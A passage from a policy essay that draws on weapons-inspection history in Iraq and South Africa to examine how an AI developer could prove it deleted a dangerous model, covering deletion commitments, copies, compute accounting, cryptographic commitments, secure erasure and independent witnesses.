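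Forden gives no threshold for a significant contradiction and acknowledges that declaring success is partly a political decision. Luck can also play a large part, since inspectors might never have seen the documents at the chicken farm if Hussein Kamel had not fled. Even a sound conclusion can be incomplete. In 2014 Iraq reported several kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds at Mosul. According to Kelley, the IAEA apparently hadn't known about them in 2012, when it concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material. The discovery was embarrassing but did not suggest a hidden bomb programme.

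Forden's test may work unusually well for nuclear programmes, because making highly enriched uranium takes a large plant and years of work. Iraq's account of its biological weapons programme failed the test because the contradictions were about the weapons themselves, including which agents had been in which warheads.

### Kelley's six lessons

Kelley inspected South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and draws six lessons from them:

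1. Do not destroy evidence before someone has analysed it thoroughly.
2. Do not give away inspection rights, because they are hard to recover. In Libya the IAEA stopped inspecting missile factories that had furnaces suitable for melting uranium, because the factories did not handle nuclear material.
3. Use inspectors with broad industrial experience. Two nuclear inspectors who visited a biological plant in Libya could tell that it was not nuclear, but not what it was for.
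4. Protect sensitive information. Some inspectors in Iraq showed their hosts secret aerial photographs to speed things up.
5. Expect that other countries may not accept the results of disarmament. Kelley's examples are mostly practical, such as governments that refused to take back Iraq's leftover reactor fuel.
6. Protect the inspectors' integrity, because their credibility depends on it. UNSCOM let some missile inspectors plant sensing devices that had nothing to do with its mandate, and Kelley thinks this damaged its reputation beyond repair.

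The first lesson explains much of the difficulty in both countries. Because South Africa destroyed its weapons early, inspectors had to rely on indirect evidence, and Iraq's early destruction left them with craters and ingots. Kelley also applies the lesson to the inspectors. Supervised destruction preserves evidence only if the supervisors record what they are destroying. In 1991 the IAEA's team feared that its mission might end within months, so it hurried to destroy centrifuge parts and nuclear buildings. When inspectors later asked about a building they had blown up, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they blew it up. The team also lost the chance to learn how Iraq's rotor designs had developed.

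### Was South Africa's success political?

A sceptic could argue that governments believed South Africa and doubted Iraq because they wanted to. In January 2003 the Bush administration published *What Does Disarmament Look Like?*, which held up South Africa as a model. One of its tests was that a regime's behaviour should be "transparent, not secretive". That same month *Wolfowitz* (Rhem, 2003), a US military news report on a speech by the deputy defence secretary, quoted praise for South Africa's openness and the thousands of documents it had provided. South Africa did provide those documents, but until it confessed in March 1993 it would have failed the White House's test, because it had dismantled its bombs in secret, misled inspectors and, just before confessing, shredded most of its weapons documents.

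The evidence about South Africa's programme was incomplete. When the IAEA reported in September 1993, nobody had properly measured the tails (the depleted uranium left over from enrichment), the agency had agreed not to investigate foreign suppliers, and managers had refused to show inspectors the workshop at Somchem. Kelley writes that the agency's summary reports were partly meant to help South Africa show that it had ended the programme responsibly. South Africa was also allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under safeguards, whereas the United States removed even a single cylinder of uranium gas from Libya. Kelley attributes the difference to trust between governments, over which the IAEA had no control.

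In Iraq's case, Kelley says that as late as 2003 the United States kept pressing the IAEA's team to state publicly that there were "unsettled issues", choosing minor ones that inspectors were unlikely ever to resolve. Rumours also circulated that Iraq had buried highly enriched uranium in graveyards. Inspectors had already established that Iraq could not make the material, and they had accounted for all it had imported, but critics cited their refusal to dig as a sign of weakness. After Security Council members heard Blix's report on 7 March 2003, some wanted more time for inspections, while others insisted that Iraq had not made the strategic decision to comply, according to a United Nations press release (2003).

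Politics does not explain everything, though. South Africa had few friends in 1991. The United States had imposed sanctions on it and broken an agreement to supply fuel for its research reactor. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos remembered the pressure to satisfy the IAEA's African member states, which had "a loud voice" in the agency. Many of the inspectors who arrived in 1993 expected their hosts to lie. Trust came partly from the evidence, so it cannot fully explain why people accepted that evidence.

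Politics seems to have mattered most after the inspectors reached their conclusions. The IAEA came to similar nuclear findings in both countries by following the evidence, even though one government had invited it and the other had obstructed it for years. Governments then decided how much remaining doubt to tolerate. They accepted South Africa's account long before anyone had finished measuring the country's waste. In 2003 the United States and Britain did not accept Iraq's account, even on the nuclear question, where inspectors had the strongest evidence.

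### What two cases cannot establish

Most of the differences between the two countries favoured South Africa, so we cannot tell from these two cases how much each advantage mattered, or whether South Africa would have been believed without one of them. Comparing weapons within Iraq helps isolate the value of independent records, but imperfectly, because missiles also leave more behind than anthrax does when destroyed.

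Libya's case suggests that a country can still be believed after it has cheated. In 2003 other governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts to Libya that violated the spirit of its promises. Libya then handed over bomb drawings that Western intelligence agencies hadn't known about. Volunteering unknown evidence is persuasive because a cheat would usually keep it. Kelley and a French colleague investigated Libya's weapons work in about 30 person-days and found its declaration largely true. But the inspectors had no outside intelligence to guide them, and every site that Libya declared was within about 100 km of Tripoli. Britain and the United States also wanted the matter settled, so this case also can't show how much of the trust came from evidence and how much from politics.

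A more serious limitation is that South Africa and Iraq had both largely disarmed by the time their final claims were judged. Their histories show how an honest claim can be believed or rejected, but they are little help in estimating how often the same methods would catch a well-prepared cheat. The 5 per cent in the table is the number an inspector would most like to know, and it cannot be estimated from these cases. A government that hid one bomb, kept consistent books and welcomed inspectors everywhere else might now appear in the literature as another successful case of disarmament.

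## How does deleting an AI model differ from destroying a weapon?

Iraq and South Africa had to show that they had destroyed physical objects, each of which could be in only one place at a time. An AI model is a file, and its developer may have copies of it on many machines, some owned by other companies. Even so, one leading developer has promised in writing to delete a model that it could not keep secure.

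### Which developers have promised deletion

Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, raised the possibility of deleting a model in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic worried that merely possessing a powerful model could be dangerous, because somebody might steal the weights. It planned to test its models at intervals during training, so a model could become too dangerous for the company's existing security before anyone noticed. If that happened, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether the danger "merits deletion of the weights".

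By May 2025 Anthropic had turned this option into a promise. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide at once, Anthropic would first try a stopgap, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, the policy stated, "we will delete model weights". Anthropic expected to need this step only rarely. A footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to build a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection.

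Neither version required Anthropic to keep a record of the deletion or let an outsider watch it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have told the US government about any model that needed more than its basic safeguards. The government would then at least have known that the model had existed, whereas Iraq left most of its remaining missiles out of its first declaration. An outside reviewer would have checked about once a year whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy had no procedure for proving a deletion.

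Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, point out that it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not make the risks acceptable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, does not mention deleting weights. (The policy is not the company's only statement on the subject. Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with a California law, which covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents.)

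One reason Anthropic rewrote its policy also applies to deletion. According to Williams and Freund, a model reaching a danger threshold under the old policy could be so expensive that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Deletion would be among the most expensive consequences, because the developer would lose a model it had paid heavily to train. Iraq had a similar incentive to stay silent when it feared another admission would prolong the sanctions.

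Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover its public models and any internal models in use that pose significantly greater risks, and they review decisions to start using such models between reports. A model that Anthropic trained and then deleted without ever using would apparently not be covered, so outsiders might never learn that it had existed.

Other developers seem to have promised less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares and quotes the safety frameworks of 12 companies. In its sections on halting deployment and development, only the extract from Anthropic's old policy mentions deletion. Microsoft would pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk, Amazon would not deploy the model, and OpenAI would halt further development of its most dangerous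 class of models until it had specified adequate safeguards. None of these steps would delete the weights. None of the extracts requires a record or a witness for a deletion, but METR quotes only parts of each policy, so the full texts may include such a requirement.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Häggström objects in *On model weight preservation* that the company might discover a model's dangers only after releasing it, and would then have to break this promise. For over three months, until the February rewrite, Anthropic was committed both to keeping its released models and to deleting any model it could not secure. Because Anthropic normally keeps its released models, outsiders have good reason to ask for proof if it says it has deleted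 one.

### Copies and remnants

Each of South Africa's bombs weighed about a tonne. A large AI model is much easier to move. Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and that each takes two bytes to store. The whole model takes up

$$10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ terabytes}$$

and fits on one drive small enough to carry in a pocket. Sending it over a network at 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. The copy would be identical to the original, and anyone who had it could make more.

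Copying also defeats the method that nuclear inspectors rely on most, which is measuring material to see whether any is missing. If someone removes 50 kg of uranium from a vault, an inspector can discover the loss by weighing what remains. But copying a model leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector could find every declared copy in place and still not know whether another existed.

Remnants are also less useful as evidence of destruction. Pieces of missile engines helped show that Iraq had destroyed its missiles, but a readable piece of a model on a disk would show that the deletion was incomplete. If the developer had wiped the disk properly, an inspector who arrived later could not tell from the disk what it had once held.

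A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, can identify an exact copy of a model. But changing a single parameter or encrypting the file changes the fingerprint, so a search for the original fingerprint would miss any altered or encrypted copy.

A witness would also need to know that the file on the screen was the real model. In its published security plans, Anthropic (2026) describes planting fake model weights to detect intruders. A developer may therefore hold convincing decoys, and watching it delete one would not show that the real model was gone.

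Iraq argued that its mustard shells no longer mattered after several years. A developer couldn't dismiss a lost copy of a model just because it was old, since a file can remain perfect for as long as somebody keeps copying it to working drives. The danger it poses may still change. Anthropic noted in 2023 that a model might later need less protection if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. It also acknowledged that new techniques might make a stolen model more capable than anyone had expected.

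### What the developer would have to delete

Several kinds of file can preserve a model's abilities or help someone recreate them. The list below is an inference from how developers build and store models, and no safety framework includes it as a standard for deletion.

| Item | What it is | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The finished model | Anyone with suitable hardware can run it |
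| Checkpoints | Snapshots from different points in training | A late one may be nearly as capable as the finished model |
| Fine-tuned versions | Copies with extra training for a particular purpose | They usually keep most of the original's abilities |
| Compressed versions | Copies that store each parameter less precisely | At half a byte per parameter, the example model takes up only 500 gigabytes |
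| Distilled versions | Other models, often smaller, trained to imitate the original's answers | They may have picked up the dangerous ability |
| Backups | Spare copies, often made automatically | Staff may forget that they exist |
| Partners' copies | Copies on the machines of cloud companies or customers | The developer may be unable to wipe them itself |
| Training data, code and settings | The materials for making the model | They allow the developer to train it again |
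| Know-how | What the staff remember | Nobody can delete it |

A developer that deleted a dangerous model but kept a version trained to refuse dangerous requests would keep nearly everything that made the model dangerous. Anthropic explained in 2023 that someone could almost certainly undo such training for less than 1 per cent of what the model had cost to train. It therefore treated a model as dangerous if it had been dangerous at any stage of training, even if the finished version refused to help.

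Distilled versions are harder to judge. A developer could reasonably keep one that writes good summaries but contains no useful knowledge about weapons. Outsiders would then have to trust the developer's tests of that model as well as the developer's account of the deletion.

For partners' copies, the developer needs a list of where it has sent the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how models on partners' systems would meet its security standard, and that documentation would be a good starting point. A list would not be enough if the developer had published the weights. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* still includes open release among the ways the company may distribute its models. Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, the model would remain available even if Meta wiped all its own disks.

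Training data and code raise the problem that Iraq's blueprints did. A developer that kept its data, code and settings could train a similar model again, and better methods would probably make this cheaper over time. In a worked example in its 2026 policy, Anthropic imagines that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years the developer would need only

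$$\frac{1}{3 \times 3} = \frac{1}{9}$$

of the original computing to reach the same level of ability. Deletion would still be worthwhile, because a thief could no longer steal a finished model and the developer would need time and many chips to replace it. But the protection would weaken each year.

Destroying the data and code as well would make retraining harder, but it could also destroy evidence of which models the developer had made. South Africa faced the same choice with its log books. The developer could at least keep records of when each training run took place and how much computing it used, since these reveal much less about how to build the model.

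### Computing records as a material balance

Training a leading AI model requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A developer can't use the same hour of a chip's time twice, so computing time can go into a balance much as uranium can:

$$\text{unexplained} = \text{available} - \text{declared use} - \text{idle time}$$

Suppose that a developer has 100,000 chips. Over 90 days, they provide

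$$100{,}000 \times 24 \times 90 = 216 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

The developer's records account for 200 million of these chip-hours, including idle time, which leaves 16 million unexplained. If the deleted model took 20 million chip-hours to train, 16 million is too few to train a second model in the same way, whereas 50 million would be enough for two. South Africa's plant logs set the same kind of limit on how much highly enriched uranium (HEU) it could have produced.

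This balance has the same weaknesses as Iraq's. A developer could hide some of its chips or rent others under another name, which would make the first number too low. It could also record a secret training run as ordinary research. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes one answer to both problems. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would have to produce training records that explained the snapshots. Regulators would also track chip sales so nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large training run.

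Developers may soon keep useful records for their own purposes. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. It ties this plan to the point when AI can automate or dramatically speed up research. Like South Africa's plant logs, these records would be more convincing because their owner kept them for its own use, but only if outsiders had reason to believe nobody had edited them.

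Even perfect computing records would not reveal an extra copy of a model, because copying a file takes storage and a network connection but no time on AI chips. Running the copy does take chips, though far fewer than training. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, 25 chips are just enough to hold the 2-terabyte model. Over 90 days, they would use 54,000 chip-hours, or 0.025 per cent of the developer's total. If undoing the model's safety training took 1 per cent of the computation used to train it, that would be 200,000 chip-hours, or about 0.09 per cent of the total. Both amounts are too small to notice among the 16 million chip-hours that were already unexplained.

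Records of access to the weights come closer to accounting for the copies. Anthropic has described a system in which employees must give a reason and get approval for temporary access, which staff and automated tools monitor. Version 2.2 of its policy also called for strict control over copies on company networks. Such records could show who had an opportunity to copy the model. They would not include copying that bypassed the system, and the developer controls them, so they are weaker evidence than the supplier's records that helped UNSCOM account for Iraq's imported missiles.

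### Deletion on the owner's word

Companies have had to delete data and algorithms before, usually with little outside checking. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data about quiz takers and their Facebook friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that this had affected up to 87 million people.

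After the *Guardian* reported on the data in December 2015, Facebook told those involved to delete it and certify that they had done so. Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and Christopher Wylie, a former employee, all gave assurances. Wylie later said that this had meant ticking a box and signing a form. In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that copies still existed and that it had seen some of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica insisted that it had deleted everything. Facebook then sent forensic auditors to the company's London office, but the British data protection regulator asked them to leave so that it could search the office itself.

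The certificates were weak evidence because it was very easy to sign one falsely. They also covered only what each signatory knew about. Someone could honestly certify that one computer didn't contain the data while a colleague kept a copy on another.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy algorithms as well as data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms derived from Facebook data, but the company had already filed for bankruptcy.

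The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, accepted a sworn statement as proof of deletion. The FTC had accused Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed with users' facial data. The company then had to confirm this in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. Apart from the threat of prosecution for lying, this part of the order relied on the word of a company accused of breaking an earlier promise to delete data.

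The FTC used similar terms in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from a weight-loss app for children. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system and any models derived from them. Rite Aid had to confirm the deletion in writing and also tell other companies that had received the images to delete them. The FTC can demand further records and sworn reports under such orders, but none of the three orders required an independent witness to the deletion.

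The threat of prosecution does make a statement more informative. If half of all cheats refused to swear falsely, while every honest company signed, then by the formula used earlier a sworn statement would reduce an inspector's suspicion from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 33\%$$

A sworn statement that a model has been deleted may be good enough for a photo app, where the main purpose is to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have used. The risk of relying on one would be far too high for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. A sworn statement also does little about copies that the signer doesn't know exist.

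### What researchers have learned from arms control

Researchers have looked to arms control for ways to verify rules on AI, though mainly rules about building and using models. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development need be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had managed before. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an early inspection system, even an incomplete one, with powers they could expand quickly when they had the political will. The IAEA's history supports setting up a system early, since the agency already had inspectors and legal agreements when it began looking harder for undeclared material in the 1990s.

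*Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) compares agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls, including cases in which countries broke the rules. It draws lessons about verification, enforcement and the balance between openness and security in future AI agreements.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and other colleagues described six ways to check large-scale AI development and use. These included security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies still had to be built or thoroughly tested. The chip-based methods would do little to find a model on a drive in a cupboard, because a stored model isn't running on any chips. A whistleblower might reveal a copy that no device could detect, but inspectors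 can't count on a defection like Hussein Kamel's.

All of this work concerns rules on developing and using AI, so applying the histories of Iraq and South Africa to a developer that says it has deleted a model is an inference. The comparison is strongest for records, because in all three cases the owner knows what it made and outsiders have to decide whether to trust its accounts. A properly deleted model leaves nothing for inspectors to weigh or dig up, so the comparison is weakest for physical evidence.

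## How could an AI developer prove that it deleted a model?

An AI developer could never completely prove that it deleted a model. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, point out that a dishonest company can always make secret copies of data, so in general nobody can prove deletion. But a developer can prove narrower facts, such as that it held a particular model on a particular date, and that a witness watched it wipe every copy on a list. If it also kept good records of where the model went, outsiders may reasonably conclude that a hidden copy is unlikely.

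Most of the methods come from published work on data security and AI auditing. The idea of combining them into a witnessed deletion, which an independent party observes and records, is an inference from the histories of Iraq and South Africa.

### Calling a witness before deleting anything

The developer should tell a witness about the model before deleting it. The notice puts on record that the model existed and lets someone examine it, though it isn't evidence of deletion. Inspectors who arrived late in Iraq and South Africa could still examine fragments or uranium, but a properly wiped model leaves no such remains.

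In an emergency, such as an intruder on the network, waiting a day for a witness could be too risky. Usually the urgent need is to stop people running or copying the model, and staff can do that by disconnecting the machines that hold it and withdrawing everyone's access. Anthropic's 2023 policy took roughly this approach, with an immediate lockdown and a later decision about deletion. If even a locked-down copy is too dangerous to keep for a day, a developer that has prepared for this can destroy the encryption keys at once and leave the unreadable files for the witness.

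Staff should then stop every automatic process that copies, moves or removes files, including the routine clean-up of old logs. Next, they should list every copy of the model. As Garg and colleagues note, even an honest company can't delete data it can't locate. The list therefore has to draw on earlier records. A storage inventory shows where copies are now, while access logs show who has read the files and might have copied them.

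A developer can draw up a material balance for copying by accounting for every time the logs show that somebody read the complete weights. Suppose the logs show 40 such readings. Staff loaded the model onto chips to run it in 31 cases, and made copies that appear in the inventory in eight. The developer should find out what happened in the remaining case before it wipes anything. This method would miss any copying that bypassed the logs.

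Network records can set an upper limit on how much data left a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that building closely. They propose this for checking how people use a model, but it would also help verify deletion. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and only 1.5 terabytes of data had left the building since training began, nobody could have sent out a complete, uncompressed copy over the network.

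Someone could still have sent out a 500-gigabyte compressed version or carried out a drive in a bag, so the developer would need a much tighter limit on outgoing data and searches at the door. A data centre that serves the public also sends out far more than 1.5 terabytes. The method is therefore most useful for a model that the developer has always kept on isolated machines.

### Committing to the list

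Iraq kept revising its dates and quantities when inspectors found contradictions. A developer can make such changes obvious by committing to its list before it deletes the model.

The developer would use hashes, digital fingerprints that identify exact copies of a file. One widely used type of hash is 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, or to recover a model's weights from its hash.

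The developer hashes each copy of the model and adds the hash to the list, with the copy's location and the serial number of its drive. It then hashes the whole list and gives that final hash to the witness or publishes it. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), such a commitment must be "hiding", meaning that it reveals nothing about the contents, and "binding", meaning that the developer can't later pass off a different list as the original.

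A plain hash might not hide a short list very well. Someone who suspected that a particular cloud company held a copy could write out likely versions of the list, hash them and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the list before hashing it.

The developer can also arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash combines the two below it. It can then prove that one entry was on the original list by revealing only that entry and about 20 other hashes, even if the list has a million entries. A regulator could check what happened to the copy at one cloud company without learning where else the developer stores its files.

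The commitment proves that the developer had settled on this list by a certain date, but the list could still be false or incomplete. However, leaving out a copy would be a lasting risk for the developer. If an identical file turned up five years later, its hash would match an entry on the list, and anyone the developer had shown that entry could confirm that the file was the model the developer claimed to have deleted.

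### Checking that it is the right model

The witness also has to know that the files are the dangerous model, not decoys. The easiest check is to compare the files' hash with one the developer gave an outsider when it finished training or testing the model.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar problem in safety testing, where an evaluator needs to know that the developer has supplied the right model. One of their suggestions is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved. The evaluator would confirm that the weights inside it matched those being trained or used by the public. They warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

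If no outsider has an earlier hash, the witness can run the model and ask it questions. Its answers should closely match those the developer recorded earlier, and it should score as well as before on the tests that caused the alarm. The witness should include new questions of similar difficulty, because a developer could train a weaker model to repeat the old answers.

Cryptography may eventually make this check much stronger. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each answer came from it. If a developer used such a system during safety tests, a witness could later confirm that the model about to be deleted was the one that gave the dangerous answers.

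The FlashProve prototype has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). At the upper figure, proving 500 test answers would take about as much computation as producing 47,500 ordinary ones. That is far too much for everyday use, but probably manageable for a rare event like a deletion.

Developers may object that a witness who handles the weights could leak them. Attackers do target organizations that could serve as witnesses. METR (2026), for example, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

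But the witness can calculate the hash on an isolated machine in the developer's building, without taking the weights away. The hash is only 32 bytes long, so the developer can easily inspect everything the witness carries out. The witness also needs some control over the machine, because the developer could rig it to display the expected hash regardless of what is on the disk.

### Wiping disks and destroying keys

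Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in an index. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current American standard for erasing data more thoroughly.

NIST's July 2025 draft defined sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". This resembles the IAEA's test for destroyed bomb parts, which also depended on how hard the destruction would be to undo. NIST's standard has three methods. "Clear" protects against ordinary recovery software, "purge" should also prevent recovery in a laboratory, and "destroy" also leaves the drive unusable.

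Overwriting works well on magnetic disks, but it may miss fragments of old data on solid-state drives, which have spare memory cells and move data among them. For solid-state drives, staff should use the built-in erase command or rely on encryption.

If the developer has stored the weights only in encrypted form, it can use cryptographic erasure, which means destroying every copy of the key and leaving the encrypted files in place. A typical key is 256 bits long, so an attacker without it would face about $10^{77}$ possibilities. Destroying the key can take seconds, and it makes even backup tapes in a distant warehouse unreadable.

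The developer must then show that no copy of the key survives, and a 256-bit key is short enough to write on a scrap of paper. Running the model also required decrypting the weights, so an unencrypted copy may exist. According to NIST's summary of the changes, the final NIST standard includes more guidance on destroying keys and on when a company may rely on keys managed outside the storage device.

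Ideally, a tamper-resistant device would create the key, keep it inside the device, and log its destruction. Alternatively, the developer and the witness could each hold part of the key, so that neither could decrypt the files alone. The witness could then destroy its part and testify to this firsthand. This method would still fail if the developer had recorded the whole key while using it.

If the developer destroys the key before the witness arrives, nobody can open the encrypted files to check what they contain. Before destroying the key, the developer would need to show an outsider that the files came from the right weights, and deposit hashes of both the files and the weights. The witness could then at least confirm that the encrypted files are the same ones the outsider saw. Staff should wipe the files afterwards in case a copy of the key turns up.

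### Overwriting 100 petabytes

A witness who watches an ordinary wipe has to trust the device's report that the wipe worked. Proof of secure erasure reduces the need for that trust. The witness sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room left for the model.

The witness could save time by asking for a hash of the data, but the hash would have to include a secret number that the witness revealed only after sending everything. Otherwise the device could calculate the hash as the data arrived and store none of it.

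Garg and colleagues allow for such methods as an exception to their general rule, but only if the verifier can make assumptions about how much storage the company has. Suppose a developer has 100 petabytes of storage, or $10^{17}$ bytes, and the witness can send one terabit per second. Filling the storage would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{17} \text{ bits}}{10^{12} \text{ bits per second}} = 800{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 9.3 \text{ days}$$

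The witness needn't read everything back. To keep a 2-terabyte model, the developer's machines would have to discard 2 terabytes of the random data, or 0.002 per cent. Checking one random block would almost certainly miss this, but if the witness checked 150,000 blocks, the chance of catching it would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.00002)^{150{,}000} \approx 95\%$$

With blocks of one megabyte, the witness would have to read only 150 gigabytes.

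The proof depends on the witness knowing how much memory the machines have. If 100 petabytes of solid-state drives had another 7 per cent of spare capacity that the witness didn't know about, the developer could hide 3,500 copies of the model there. The machines must also have no outside help during the test. Otherwise the developer could send the model elsewhere, or fetch the random data from another computer when the witness asked for it.

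The developer would also have to move all its other data off the machines first, and could move a copy of the model along with it. Proof of secure erasure is therefore better suited to a few dedicated machines than to a whole data centre. Even if the proof worked perfectly, the witness would learn nothing about any drive the developer had left off the list.

### Removing data from a model is a different problem

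Some published proofs of deletion concern a model's training data rather than the model itself. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) addresses how a company could prove that it had removed one person's data from a model. Examining the model is not enough, because training with and without that data can produce identical parameters.

In their scheme, the company instead proves how it made the model. It first proves that it trained the model on a particular dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it updated the model by an agreed procedure and that the new dataset excludes the person's data. They tested the scheme on simple models, such as linear regression and small neural networks.

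As with the method in *ZK-APEX*, the proof doesn't show what happened to the old model. Balan and colleagues describe six stages of an AI system's development and use that cryptography could help verify. The last is unlearning, and none covers deleting a whole model. A developer that said it had "provably unlearned" a dangerous ability could prove at most that it had followed a particular procedure, and it might still have the original model.

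### The signed record

After the wiping, the developer and the witness should sign a record of it. The NIST standard already provides for a certificate for each storage device. Blancco, which sells erasure software, lists the important fields as the manufacturer, model, serial number, sanitisation method (such as purge) and technique (such as overwriting). The witness should insist on both verification and validation. According to Blancco, the 2025 version of the standard distinguishes more clearly between verification, which confirms that the operation finished, and validation, which confirms that it effectively sanitised the data.

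These fields identify a drive but not what was on it, so even accurate certificates would not show that any of the drives had held the dangerous model. For a model, the record should also include the hash of every copy, the commitment to the list, an explanation of how the witness identified the files, and everything the witness asked for and did not get. Digital signatures would show who signed the record and reveal any later changes, but they would not show that the record was true.

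Each partner that held a copy should sign its own record of the deletion, preferably with a witness present, because the developer can't vouch for deletions on machines it doesn't control. A record signed only by insiders would be as weak as the paperwork for Project Coast's chemicals.

The developer should keep the logs behind the record so that others can check it later. Records can help somebody rebuild what the owner destroyed, as with South Africa's log books. This risk is smaller for a deleted model, because hashes, file sizes, serial numbers and access times are almost useless for training one. Detailed training records are more sensitive, but the developer could seal them under outside supervision.

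At least two organisations should hold the surviving records, since the IAEA lost most of its daily records from South Africa.

### Who could be the witness?

A witness has to be independent enough for outsiders to believe and skilled enough to spot a decoy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that the organisations that assess its models need expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

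A government institute might have legal powers and staff with security clearances. But its government might want the model for itself, and other governments might not believe its report. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Two-country treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties among many countries used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time. The paper argues that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

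They also warn that AI inspectors would be hard to recruit. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Watching a wipe requires less skill than judging whether a model is dangerous, but the witness would still need an expert who could recognise a rigged machine.

Private auditors could also do the work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. To protect secrets, a company could show some information only to part of the auditing team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level,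 and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two were not yet feasible.

METR's work at Anthropic is one example of the access outsiders can get. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

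In November METR published a more ambitious assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A small team spent 11 weeks on it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

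METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

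Similar terms might work for a deletion if redactions couldn't hide how many copies the witness found on the list, how many it saw destroyed and how many remained unexplained. Readers wouldn't need details of how the developer trained the model. Limited access would be a bigger problem than redactions. METR could estimate the pace of research without seeing every system, but any system that the witness couldn't enter might contain a copy of the model.

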